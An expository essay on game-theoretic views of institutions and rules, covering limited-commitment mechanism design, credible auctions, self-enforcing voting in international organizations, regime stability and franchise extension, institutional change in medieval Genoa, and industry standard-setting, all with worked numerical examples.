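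In *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, the economic historian Avner Greif takes a position closer to Schotter's. He describes an institution as a combination of rules, beliefs and behavior that support one another. People follow the rules because they expect others to, and the behavior they then see confirms their expectations. Rules can last in this way only if each person finds it best to follow them.

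Greif still considers stated rules important. Medieval Maghribi merchants hired agents to trade for them abroad and shared information about which agents were honest. In another possible equilibrium, merchants would have hired nobody, and any agent they did hire would have cheated. A merchant could not work out by reasoning alone which equilibrium he was in, so he needed a commonly known rule to predict what others would do.

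Myerson's standard of enforcement draws on both views. Either player in a chess game could grab the other's king, but would damage their own reputation by doing so. The larger game of life thus supports a set of legal moves, among which the players remain free to choose. A single equilibrium of the larger game can't describe this freedom, because it would specify every move of the chess game. Game theorists call such a set a *curb set*, short for "closed under rational behavior". As long as everyone expects the others to stay within the set, nobody has a reason to leave it.

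A large game can contain many curb sets, so theory alone may not predict which rules a society will have. Myerson regards this as a strength because it leaves room for culture and tradition. Anyone can write a new constitution, but acting on it is treason because other people recognize the existing one and expect one another to punish those who don't. In Thomas Schelling's term, the existing constitution is a *focal point*, something people coordinate on because each expects the others to.

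When players choose their own rules, a vote to drive on the right can succeed just by changing what they expect of one another. If they vote for the subsidy of 7, they must also give an inspector a reason to be honest, because the cost-7 firm would still want to cheat. The inspector can be a member of the group, and Hurwicz notes that Ostrom and her coauthors emphasize enforcement by a group's own members.

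### When the rule maker wants to change the rules

So far, the danger has come mostly from people who break rules someone else made. But rule makers may also want to change their own rules after learning something from them. *Limited commitment* means that rule makers cannot promise not to change or break their rules later.

A seller has one painting, which is worth nothing to her. A buyer values it at 10 with probability 0.6 and at 4 with probability 0.4, and only he knows which. She can offer it in each of two periods, and both she and the buyer discount second-period payoffs by a factor of 0.9. If she could commit to her prices in advance, she would charge 10 in both periods. A buyer who values the painting at 10 would buy at once, so her expected revenue would be 6.

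Without commitment, this plan fails. If a high-valuation buyer always bought in the first period, the seller would infer from an unsold painting that the buyer valued it at 4 and would cut the price to 4. A high-valuation buyer who foresees this can wait and gain 6 in the second period, which is worth 5.4 to him in the first. He therefore won't pay more than 4.6 in the first period. If the seller charges 4.6 and then 4, she expects to earn 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 4 = 4.2.

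Ronald Coase pointed out in 1972 that a monopolist who sells a durable good competes with her own future offers. Later economists proved that, under some conditions, she loses almost all of her monopoly profit. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed that, under other conditions and with no final period, a very patient seller can keep nearly all of it.

### Deciding what the rule maker will learn

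The usual revelation principle does not apply to a seller who cannot commit to future prices, because she would use a buyer's honest report to set the next price. Earlier researchers therefore had to consider buyers who sometimes lie, and work out what the seller would infer from each report.

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta instead treat the seller's information as part of the mechanism. The buyer reports privately to a device, which the seller has programmed but can't look inside. The device determines what happens in the current period and sends a public message. In the example, the seller could use the following rules in the first period:

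1. If the buyer reports 10, the device sells him the painting for 10 with probability 5/9. Otherwise, it announces "no sale".
2. If the buyer reports 4, the device always announces "no sale".

After "no sale", the seller can't tell whether the buyer has a low valuation or has a high valuation and was unlucky. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a high valuation is (0.6 × 4/9)/(0.6 × 4/9 + 0.4) = 0.4. At that belief, a price of 10 brings her 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, the same as a price of 4, so she is willing to keep the price at 10. A high-valuation buyer then has nothing to gain by waiting or lying.

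| | First period | Second period | Seller's expected revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller can commit | Price of 10 | Price of 10 | 6 |
| Seller learns the buyer's valuation | Price of 4.6 | Price of 4 | 4.2 |
| Device hides part of the information | Sale at 10 to 5/9 of high-valuation buyers | Price of 10 | 5.73 |

The seller recovers most of what she lost by limiting what she will know later. She delays some sales, which costs her a little, but she no longer has a reason to cut the price.

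Doval and Skreta prove that theorists can restrict attention to devices of this form, which they call *canonical mechanisms*. The agent reports a type, and the device announces a belief about that type. In the example, "no sale" amounts to announcing a 40% probability that the valuation is high. The current period's outcome can depend on the report only through the announced belief. When an uninformed designer picks a new mechanism each period, any equilibrium outcome can also be reached in an equilibrium where the designer uses canonical mechanisms, the agent takes part and reports truthfully, and the announced belief is correct. To coordinate what they do next, the designer and agent may also need to observe a random public signal, such as a coin toss.

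The designer's problem is then to choose the best mechanism subject to four constraints. As usual, the agent must be willing to take part and to report honestly. The announced beliefs must average out to the designer's original belief, as they do here because 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6. The fourth constraint, which replaces a promise, is that whatever the designer does next must be the best choice given the announced belief.

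The seller could also have earned 5.73 by posting a price of 10 in both periods, if a high-valuation buyer bought in the first period with probability 5/9. Such a buyer is indifferent about when to buy, so this is also an equilibrium. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) show that posted prices are optimal when there are two possible valuations and no final period, although rationing does equally well. With a continuous range of valuations and two periods, they find that rationing can do strictly better than posted prices. Skreta had earlier found that posted prices were optimal in that setting, but in her model the seller could see the buyer's messages.

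Results of this kind therefore depend on what the rule maker can observe. *A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2023) makes the same point about the standard models, which contain an implicit assumption about the players' information. The device also brings back the problem of who guards the guardians, because somebody must keep the buyer's report secret from the seller who set it up. After "no sale", she would want to know the report so that she could charge 10 or 4 accordingly. If a high-valuation buyer thought she could find out, he would report 4.

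### Rules the seller can break without getting caught

Doval and Skreta's seller can't commit to next period's rules, but she follows the current ones. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) consider an auctioneer who may break the current rules whenever no bidder can detect it.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid exactly what the object is worth to them, since their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose the bids are 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6, but the auctioneer can claim that the other bid was 9 and charge 9. The winner sees only that he bid 10, won and paid 9, which is what he would have seen if someone had really bid 9.

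Akbarpour and Li say that the winner's observation has an "innocent explanation". A deviation is *safe* if every bidder's observations always have such an explanation, and an auction is *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation. The second-price auction is not credible. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was well above the next bid. Some companies running online advertising auctions have raised the minimum price after seeing the bids.

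A first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, is credible because he would notice being charged anything else. But bidders offer less than the object is worth to them, and they have to guess how much less from what they believe about their rivals.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Bidders can simply stay in until the price reaches their valuation. This format can be credible even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately by telephone and can invent rival bids. Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to value the object at any amount from 0 to 10, and the auctioneer starts at 5, the minimum price that maximizes her expected revenue. One bidder quits at 6. She could pretend he is still bidding and raise the price to 7, but the other bidder would then quit with probability 1/4. Her expected revenue would be 0.75 × 7 = 5.25,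 less than the 6 she can have for certain. In the second-price auction, she could overcharge without this risk because she had already seen the bid of 10.

The minimum price matters. If the auction had started at 0 and one bidder had quit at 2, the auctioneer would gain by inventing bids up to 5. The other bidder would stay in until then with probability 5/8, so the auctioneer would expect 3.125 instead of 2. Akbarpour and Li's general proof uses the same idea. Bidders do best by staying in up to their valuations whatever the auctioneer secretly does. So if cheating raised her revenue, she could have earned more by announcing the altered rules openly, and the original auction would not have been the best one for her.

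Among auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue, Akbarpour and Li find a trilemma:

| Format | Each bidder acts only once | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

No such auction has all three properties, and apart from technicalities these are the only formats that have two. The result assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' valuations are independent draws from the same distribution, which must meet a standard regularity condition. It also depends on private communication, because the auctioneer would have nothing to misreport if the bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously. Even letting some bidders compare their observations after the auction leaves her fewer ways to cheat.

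If bidders expected the auctioneer to charge the highest amount she could get away with, they would treat a second-price auction as a first-price one. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested this in a laboratory where a person played the seller, kept the revenue and could alter the outcome. Most bids fell between the theoretical predictions for a first-price auction and an honest second-price auction. Bidders therefore seem to have allowed for some cheating, but less than they should have if they expected the seller to cheat at every opportunity.

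### Voting rules for states that nobody can force to comply

An auctioneer caught breaking the rules may face a court, but sovereign states that vote on a common policy usually have no such authority above them. A state that loses the vote will therefore comply only if doing so is in its own interest. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask which voting rules can work without outside enforcement.

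In their model, members of an organization face a new proposal in each period. A proposal benefits every member equally, but only if all of them carry it out. Members with a low cost favor the proposal, and members with a high cost oppose it. Members know only their own costs. They vote, and each then decides whether to act.

Suppose there are three members, the benefit is 10, and each member's cost is independently 5 or 15 with equal probability. A supporter gains 5 from a proposal and an opponent loses 5, so the group gains overall when at least two members are in favor. Majority rule is therefore best if someone can enforce it. It gives each member an average of 1.25 per period, compared with 0.625 under unanimity.

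Without enforcement, an outvoted member can avoid its loss of 5 by refusing to act. The harshest response available to the others is never to cooperate again. If members value a payoff one period ahead at δ times the same payoff today, the outvoted member complies only if

5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1.25.

The right-hand side is the value of all future cooperation under majority rule. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.8. If δ is lower, the members' best option is to require unanimity, which needs no enforcement because no member ever has to act against its own interest.

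Maggi and Morelli show that this all-or-nothing result is general. Even in a larger organization, the members use either unanimity or the rule that would be best with enforcement. A moderately impatient group doesn't settle on a requirement in between, such as three-quarters, because raising the requirement short of unanimity makes future cooperation less valuable without reducing what an outvoted member loses by complying.

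This reverses the reasoning of Buchanan and Tullock, who started from unanimity and justified anything less by the difficulty of reaching agreement. Here majority rule is better even without that difficulty, and unanimity is a substitute for an enforcer. This may help explain why NATO requires unanimity, as does the World Trade Organization for new rules, while most United Nations agencies use some form of majority rule.

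The value of δ is higher when members are more patient, when their governments are more stable, and when the organization makes decisions more often. Majority rule should therefore be more common in organizations that decide often and whose members have stable governments. It should also be more common among members with similar preferences, even though they can agree unanimously more easily, because similarity makes future cooperation more valuable and so gives an outvoted member more to lose by refusing. Suppose that in half of all periods the three members are certain to have the same cost, while in the other half their costs are independent as before. The average payoff under majority rule rises from 1.25 to 1.875, and majority rule then works for any δ above about 0.73.

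An organization can also use different rules for different issues. A member that refuses to comply gives up the same future cooperation whatever the issue, but gains more by refusing when the stakes are high. For intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement is therefore unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority rule for the rest. The European Union does something similar, requiring unanimity on matters such as foreign policy and the admission of new members. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because states might want a veto on sensitive matters even if someone could enforce the majority's decisions.

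Payments to outvoted members can make majority rule easier to sustain. But members must also be willing to make these payments without an enforcer, and a state that favors a proposal may vote against it to get paid. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) also studies self-enforcing rules for repeated decisions and applies the analysis to the United Nations.

Maggi and Morelli acknowledge a weakness in the threat that supports majority rule. After one state has refused to comply, all the member states, including those carrying out the punishment, would be better off forgiving it and cooperating again. If states expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters them. The members then have the same problem as the seller with the painting, who couldn't promise to keep her price at 10 once she had a reason to lower it.

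## Why do rules persist when better ones are available?

In Maggi and Morelli's model, impatient states keep unanimity because nobody can enforce majority rule. Groups also keep poor rules when a better one could be enforced. They may fear what the better rule would lead to, or not know that it is better. They may also keep following an old rule because they expect everyone else to, while the conditions that support it slowly change.

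### Fear of the next step

Suppose a country is an absolute monarchy and could become a constitutional monarchy or a democracy. The elite and the middle class get these payoffs each year:

| Regime | Who can change it | Elite | Middle class | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 4 | 8 | 12 |

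Both groups prefer constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy, perhaps because the middle class invests more when its property is safe. But a middle class with the power to change the regime would then choose democracy. The elite would get 12 for one year and 4 a year after that, so it refuses the reform if it values a payoff next year at more than a quarter of the same payoff this year.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyzed problems like this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, a state is a social arrangement that determines both people's payoffs and who has the power to change it. A state is *dynamically stable* if a society that reaches it stays there. When people care enough about the future, a state is stable exactly when no group with the power to leave it prefers another stable state. This sounds circular,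 but we can apply it to one state at a time:

- Democracy is stable, because the middle class likes it best.
- Constitutional monarchy is not stable, because the middle class prefers democracy.
- Absolute monarchy is stable. The elite would prefer constitutional monarchy, but that would not last, and it does not want democracy.

The same reasoning applies to coalitions. Suppose three members of a junta have 3, 4 and 5 units of military power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of them could then expel the other. The weaker one therefore refuses to help expel the third, and all three stay.

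In both examples, an arrangement survives because the alternatives are unstable. So a reform may become possible if people make further reform harder. If the elite could veto any change to the constitutional monarchy, that regime would be stable, and the elite would agree to it. The middle class would also be better off than under absolute monarchy. But the elite must believe the middle class won't abolish the veto, which is again a problem of limited commitment.

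This theory assumes that people look ahead, unlike the voters in Barbera and Jackson's test for self-stable rules. It also rules out loops like the one in which five voters kept switching between requiring two votes and requiring three.

Even a small risk of further change can block a reform. Suppose a constitutional monarchy would turn into a democracy with some fixed probability each year, and the elite discounts each year's payoffs by a factor of 0.9. The elite gains 2 a year while the constitutional monarchy lasts but loses 6 a year forever afterward, so it refuses the reform if the yearly risk is above about 3.7%. *Political Economy in a Changing World*, by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, provides a general framework for cases in which payoffs and political power change at random.

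### Why elites sometimes give up power

Despite these risks, many Western elites extended the right to vote in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did so to prevent revolution. An elite could also offer the poor money, but it would have little reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. If the poor are a majority and get the vote, they can set taxes themselves. Extending the vote is a credible promise of future redistribution because, in the model, the elite gives up control of taxes and can't take the vote back.

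Suppose a poor person's yearly income is 1 without redistribution and 2 with as much redistribution as the economy allows. A revolution would destroy some wealth but give each poor person 1.6 a year from then on. Each year, there is a probability q that the poor can threaten revolution, and they discount future income by a factor of 0.9 per year. If the elite redistributes as much as possible when the poor can threaten revolution and not at all otherwise, a poor person in a year with a threat can expect a discounted average income of 1.1 + 0.9q a year.

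When q is 0.1, this average is only 1.19, so transfers can't prevent a revolution, but extending the vote can. When q is 0.8, the average is 1.82, and the elite can keep power by paying transfers. A poor population that threatens revolution more often is therefore less likely to get the vote, because it can rely on the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century without first becoming a democracy.

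In the original result, the elite extends the vote whenever q is below a single threshold, which is 5/9 in this example. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrected this result, which ignored the possibility that the poor might accept transfers now because they expect to get the vote at the next threat. When q is 0.2, accepting on that expectation would give them 1.74 on average, so they would not revolt and the elite could delay extending the vote. But if they expected the elite to delay every time, accepting would give them only 1.28 on average, and they would revolt.

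For any q between 1/9 and 5/9, the elite therefore randomizes in equilibrium between extending the vote and delaying, and the poor sometimes revolt when it delays. The probability of extending the vote falls from 1 to 0 as q rises across this range, so the conclusion about frequent threats still holds. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, treats democratization as a matter of degree.

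The British record fits this account fairly well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s, Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need. The Commons passed a second reform in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Britain's later reforms also show why an elite might fear that one reform will lead to others. Grey said he opposed universal suffrage and the secret ballot, but Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 and had given all adult women the vote by 1928.

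Other evidence is less favorable to the model. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 but took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, so extending the vote is not always irreversible. Democracy also does not always redistribute as the model assumes. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that it does not uniformly reduce inequality after taxes. The poor may still have expected it to, and preventing a revolution depends on their expectations.

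### Rules that produce too little information

Sometimes a rule persists because the person who could replace it doesn't know that another is better, even though nobody fears the change. Suppose half of a seller's potential customers value a good at 4 and half at 10, and the good costs nothing to make. A price of 4 earns 4 per potential customer, while a price of 10 earns 5 on average. But at a price of 4 everyone buys, so the seller learns only that everyone values the good at 4 or more, and she can keep charging 4 in the mistaken belief that nobody would pay more.

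Feng and Liu study a designer who knows how people behave under her rules but not how their types are distributed. If she keeps the rules for long enough, she learns how often people send each message. Many distributions of types may be consistent with these data. A mechanism is *stable* if it is best for her under at least one of these distributions.

The ordinary revelation principle fails here because truthful reports would lead the seller to raise her price to 10. Feng and Liu's *fictitious revelation principle* represents any incentive-compatible mechanism as truthful reports combined with a filter. For example, customers could tell a clerk their valuations, and the clerk could sell the good for 4 to everyone who reports at least 4. The clerk would tell the seller only whether each report was at least 4. The sales and what the seller can infer from them would then be the same as with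 a posted price of 4.

The principle is guaranteed to work in reverse only if the filter is not random. With a random filter, someone who lies to the clerk gets the whole lottery over messages that another type would get, while someone who sends messages directly can choose whichever message is best for her. Truthful reporting to the clerk can therefore be optimal even when no real mechanism would give people a reason to send the corresponding messages.

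Stability alone rules out very little. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the seller charges 2. She sees that 80% of people buy, and can believe that the buyers all value the good at exactly 2 and that everyone else values it at nothing. Under that belief, 2 is the best price. By the same reasoning, any price can be stable.

Feng and Liu therefore call a mechanism *robustly stable* if it remains stable whenever the seller learns the true distribution over any sufficiently small share of the population. In the example, suppose she learns that only 1% of people have valuations between 2 and 2.1. She then knows that 79% would pay 2.1, and that charging this price would raise her revenue from 1.60 to about 1.66, so a price of 2 is not robustly stable.

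A posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue, meaning that no small change in the price would earn more. If revenue rises with the price to a single peak and then falls, as it does when valuations are spread evenly, only the best price is robustly stable. The seller then ends up with the price she would have chosen if she had known the distribution of valuations. If revenue has several peaks, she can get stuck at a lower one.

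The theorem assumes that no single valuation has positive probability and that valuations occur throughout the possible range. It also assumes that revenue doesn't switch between rising and falling infinitely often. The example with valuations of exactly 4 and 10 breaks the first two assumptions, but a small change fixes this. Suppose 49% of customers have valuations spread evenly between 4 and 4.2, 49% between 10 and 10.2, and the other 2% between 0 and 12:

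| Price | Revenue per potential customer |
| --- | --- |
| 3.9 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 3.97 |
| 4.2 | 2.11 |
| 8 | 3.97 |
| 10 | 4.93 |

Revenue has local maxima only at prices of 4 and 10, so both prices are robustly stable. If a seller who charges 4 raises her price, her revenue falls and doesn't recover until the price has doubled. A small piece of information doesn't help her either, because she would switch to 10 only if she learned that about 40% of customers would pay it. Choosing between the two prices at random isn't stable, because the seller would see that 10 earned more.

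A real shop could try charging 10 for a day. Even if the seller were sure nobody would buy at that price, trying it on one day in a hundred would cost her only 1% of her revenue. Feng and Liu deliberately leave out experiments over time, so their result doesn't show that such a shop would keep the wrong price for long. The explanation is more convincing for rules that are expensive to try on a large scale. Feng and Liu mention voting rules and legislative procedures as cases where designers may not know what citizens want, but they apply their test only to a seller with one buyer.

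### Slow change in the conditions that support a rule

Better information may not be enough to change a rule that people follow mainly because they expect others to follow it. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, ask how such a rule can last in a changing world and how it can cause its own collapse. If a rule is an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to depart from it, so change seems to require an outside shock.

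Greif and Laitin argue that rules also affect the conditions that support them, such as wealth or people's loyalties. They call such a condition a *quasi-parameter* if the institution gradually changes it but small changes in it don't alter how people behave. We can treat a quasi-parameter as fixed in the short run, but over the long run we have to model how it changes.

People may keep to the old behavior because they do not know that conditions have changed or are not paying attention. Even if they notice the change, they may be unable to agree on what to do instead, so each of them relies on the old rule to predict what the others will do.

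An institution is *self-reinforcing* if its effects widen the range of conditions under which people would keep following it, and *self-undermining* if they narrow that range. A rule can be self-reinforcing without improving. In one of Greif and Laitin's examples, a public pension scheme helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children. As the population ages, the scheme offers people less for their money, but political support for it grows because more voters depend on it.

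Medieval Genoa shows how a rule can undermine itself. From 1096, its main clans governed the city together, and each refrained from attacking because the others were armed. Cooperation made the city richer, which made control of it more valuable. The clans fortified their neighborhoods, built networks of supporters and taught their members to avenge insults.

A simple calculation shows how this could lead to war. Suppose two clans share the city's yearly income equally. A surprise attack succeeds with probability 0.6, and the winner keeps all of the income from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, an attack raises a clan's expected future income by exactly one year of the city's income. A clan therefore attacks when that income is greater than the cost of fighting. Suppose this cost is normally 15 but rises to 25 when a foreign ruler might conquer a divided city:

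| Period | City's yearly income | Cost of fighting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1154, no foreign threat | 10 | 15 | Peace |
| 1154 to 1164, threat from the emperor | Rises from 10 to 20 | 25 | Peace |
| After 1164, no foreign threat | 20 | 15 | War |

The numbers are invented, but the sequence matches Greif and Laitin's account. The emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened Genoa from 1154, and the clans cooperated and expanded the city's trade. When civil wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war. The lack of a foreign threat had not caused a civil war before 1154, but by 1164 the clans had much more to fight over.

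In 1194, the clans agreed to hire an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He could deter one clan from attacking another by threatening to help the clan under attack. His threat was credible because he was due a large payment at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized the city would have no reason to pay him. This restored peace for a time, but the clans continued to arm, and the system eventually collapsed.

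In Venice, clans expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to seize power. In the simple model, an attacker with less than an even chance of winning can't gain by fighting, however rich the city becomes. The Venetians also shared the profits of government among the important clans and chose their ruler, the doge, through ten rounds that mixed lotteries with selection by committees. Clans therefore had less reason to arm, and the system grew stronger over time.

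Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice may also have started with less inequality between clans and had a series of able leaders, so comparing the two cities can't isolate the effect of their rules. Their theory is also vulnerable to hindsight, because after any collapse a historian can probably find some condition that had been getting worse. Predictions are a better test. Greif and Laitin expect the division between ethnic groups in Estonian politics to weaken as minorities assimilate, and tribal divisions in Nigerian politics to persist because Nigerians have no similar reason to assimilate.

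### How can we tell which explanation is right?

What people say about a rule is useful but weak evidence. An elite that fears democracy could admit that constitutional monarchy would be better than the current regime, but might find it more convenient to claim that such a monarchy would fail. Seeing what changes people's minds is more informative.

A reliable survey of customers would persuade the seller to raise her price. The elite already knows the benefits of constitutional monarchy, so a survey showing them would not persuade it. It would respond to a credible veto over later changes, though such a veto would make no difference to the seller. Neither a survey nor a promise would have helped Genoa's clans much in 1164 unless it changed what each clan expected the others to do.

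If slow change undermined a rule, the same shock should have little effect at one time and a large effect later, and conditions should have become less favorable to the rule in between. In Genoa, a historian could look for fortified houses and growing trade before the war began. If these conditions had not changed, the collapse would need another explanation.

Extending the vote is a harder case because riots can both threaten an elite and inform it about what people want. The timing in Britain suggests that the threat mattered more. The Commons knew from the Chartist movement of the 1830s and 1840s that many workers wanted the vote, but it did not act until unrest returned. The German case also fits this explanation. A frequent threat makes transfers credible, which would explain why German workers got welfare instead of power. Better information about what they wanted would not explain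 this. But Germany and Britain differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A rule can persist for more than one reason. A seller can try a price of 10 and return to 4 the next day, but an elite can't try democracy for a year if the new voters can refuse to give up the vote. So the elite may never learn whether democracy would be as bad for it as it fears.

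## How do firms settle on an industry standard?

An industry standard is a set of technical rules, such as a video disc format or a method for sending data between computers, that lets different firms' products work together. Rival firms usually write these rules themselves. All may gain from a standard, but each may want its own technology to be chosen because it holds patents on that technology, already sells products that use it or is ahead in developing it.

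Firms often negotiate in a standards body, a voluntary organization that seeks broad consensus and usually can't force anyone to use the resulting standard. They can instead fight a standards war, in which they compete for customers until one technology wins.

### Committees, markets and a mixture of the two

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared these routes in 1988. In a small example of their argument, two firms have two rounds to settle on a standard. The firm whose technology they adopt gets 4 and the other gets 2. If their products end up incompatible, both get 0.

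In a committee, each firm insists or concedes in each round, and they have a standard as soon as exactly one concedes. In a market, each firm either waits or commits irrevocably to its own technology. If only one commits, the other follows, but if both commit at once, their products are incompatible. In a hybrid, firms can insist, concede or commit. When both firms use the same strategy, they choose at random in equilibrium, with these results:

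| | Market | Committee | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the first round settles the matter, for better or worse | 82% | 32% | 80% |
| Chance of a common standard | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Each firm's expected payoff | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.98 |

The market is faster than a committee, but if two firms commit to different standards at the same time, they can't undo it. In a committee, two firms that each insist on their own standard in the first round can try again. The hybrid lets firms negotiate in a committee while also allowing either one to break a deadlock by committing in the market. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the hybrid does best, followed by the committee and then the market. The committee still beats the market when the firms care about speed.

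Real standards wars may be slower than this suggests, because customers wait to see who will win. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites evidence that a battle over modem standards delayed purchases, and that the announcement of a rival format temporarily slowed DVD adoption.

All three routes do worse than tossing a coin at the start, which would give each firm 3 on average. But a coin toss ignores quality. If one technology is better and only its sponsor knows how good it is, negotiation may reveal its quality. *Does the market kill bad ideas?* studies two firms, one of which has private information about its own technology. The committee has a single equilibrium, in which that firm reveals what it knows, while the market has several.

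### Holding out as a sign of quality

In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) model consensus as a *war of attrition*, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Each of two sponsors knows the quality of its own proposal and decides how long to hold out before accepting the other's. If they adopt a proposal of quality q, its sponsor gets Wq and the other gets Lq, where W is greater than L. The sponsors can't pay each other or compromise. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because of antitrust law.

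Suppose a sponsor of quality q is about to concede. Its rival is still holding out, so in equilibrium the rival's quality must be at least q. Let G(q) be the average quality of such rivals. Conceding now is worth L × G(q), so at a discount rate of r, waiting costs r × L × G(q) per unit of time. Waiting pays off only if the rival concedes at that very moment. A rival who does so also has quality q, so the sponsor gets Wq instead of Lq. If rivals concede at a rate λ, the sponsor is indifferent when

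r × L × G(q) = λ × (W − L) × q.

This condition determines how fast sponsors concede. Sponsors of better proposals hold out longer because they have more to gain from winning, while a sponsor's payoff from conceding doesn't depend on the quality of its own proposal. The better proposal therefore always wins. Farrell and Simcoe measure *vested interest* by v = (W − L)/L. Sponsors concede more slowly when v is larger.

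Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the winner's share is twice the loser's, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A firm whose proposal has quality 50 holds out for 2.9 years, and one whose proposal has quality 80 holds out for 10.2 years. If the two proposals have qualities 80 and 85, the firms wait about ten years to gain five points of quality. Even the winner would have done better with an immediate coin toss.

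Making delay more expensive does not help, because if r doubles, sponsors concede twice as fast and the total cost of delay stays the same. For similar reasons, Farrell and Simcoe doubt that committees would save much time by meeting more often.

They also consider a neutral participant who knows nothing about quality but can end the contest by choosing a proposal at random. In the example, the average quality of the chosen proposal, discounted for delay, is:

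| Winner's share compared with loser's | Hold out until someone concedes | Immediate coin toss | Hold out, then neutral tie-break | Time of tie-break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 58.9 | 50 | 60.2 | 1.4 years |
| 2 times | 53.3 | 50 | 57.3 | 1.2 years |
| 3 times | 45.7 | 50 | 54.6 | 0.8 years |

Choosing the better proposal immediately would give 66.7. A coin toss does better than an uninterrupted contest when the winner's share is more than about 2.4 times the loser's, and the tie-break does better than both in every row.

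Weak sponsors concede on schedule even when they know the tie-break is coming, because the neutral participant does best to step in only when G(q) falls to (1 + v)q. If the winner's share is twice the loser's, this happens when sponsors of quality 33.3 are about to concede. The remaining rivals average 66.7, and half as large a share of a proposal twice as good is worth the same, so these sponsors don't mind whether they win or lose. Sponsors with worse proposals would rather lose, so they concede before the coin toss, while those with better proposals wait for it.

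If very good proposals are common enough, the neutral participant should never break the tie. Sponsors may also disagree about using a tie-break. Before they know the quality of their proposals, they would often prefer one to an uninterrupted contest, but a sponsor who already has an excellent proposal wants the contest to continue.

Consensus also gives firms less reason to improve their proposals than a coin toss does, at least when rivals can't see the improvements. A better proposal benefits its sponsor only if it wins, and under consensus the benefit comes later because firms fight a war of attrition first. Improving a proposal that goes on to lose only delays the agreement. When the winner's share is twice the loser's, a one-point improvement is worth 0.5W on average under a coin toss and about 0.42W under consensus.

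The model's main weakness is that it attributes all willingness to wait to quality, when a large firm may hold out longer simply because it needs the standard less. The model also has an equilibrium in which one firm never concedes and the other gives in at once. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have been the firm that never conceded in the computer industry.

Reducing what the winner gains shortens the contest without changing who wins, so many standards bodies require members to license relevant patents on reasonable terms. Firms can also agree on a standard before investing in rival technologies, or include both in the standard, as a modem committee did when it deadlocked.

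### Commercial stakes and delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) tests whether larger private stakes slow agreement, using data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's standards. Its working groups discuss drafts at meetings and by email. A draft can become a standard only if the group's chair finds "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants. Most early members were academic and government researchers, but the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

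Simcoe follows 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average. He measures commercial stakes by the share of organizations on a group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as working on harder technology. The same groups publish documents that go through the same review but don't become standards, such as descriptions of experiments. These took 595 days on average. Firms have little reason to fight over them, so Simcoe uses them to estimate how long review would take without a conflict. He asks whether the gap between the two kinds of document is wider in more commercial groups.

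Each additional percentage point of commercial participation widened the gap by 7.8 days, with a standard error of 1.9. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents from the same group. It rises to 12.3 days, but is much less precise, when he allows that people may have given up on turning some contested drafts into standards.

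The gap widened partly because the comparison documents took 3.3 days less for each additional point. Standards took only about 4.5 days longer per point, or between four and five months over the whole rise. The eight-month figure is therefore right only if standards would also have become faster without conflict.

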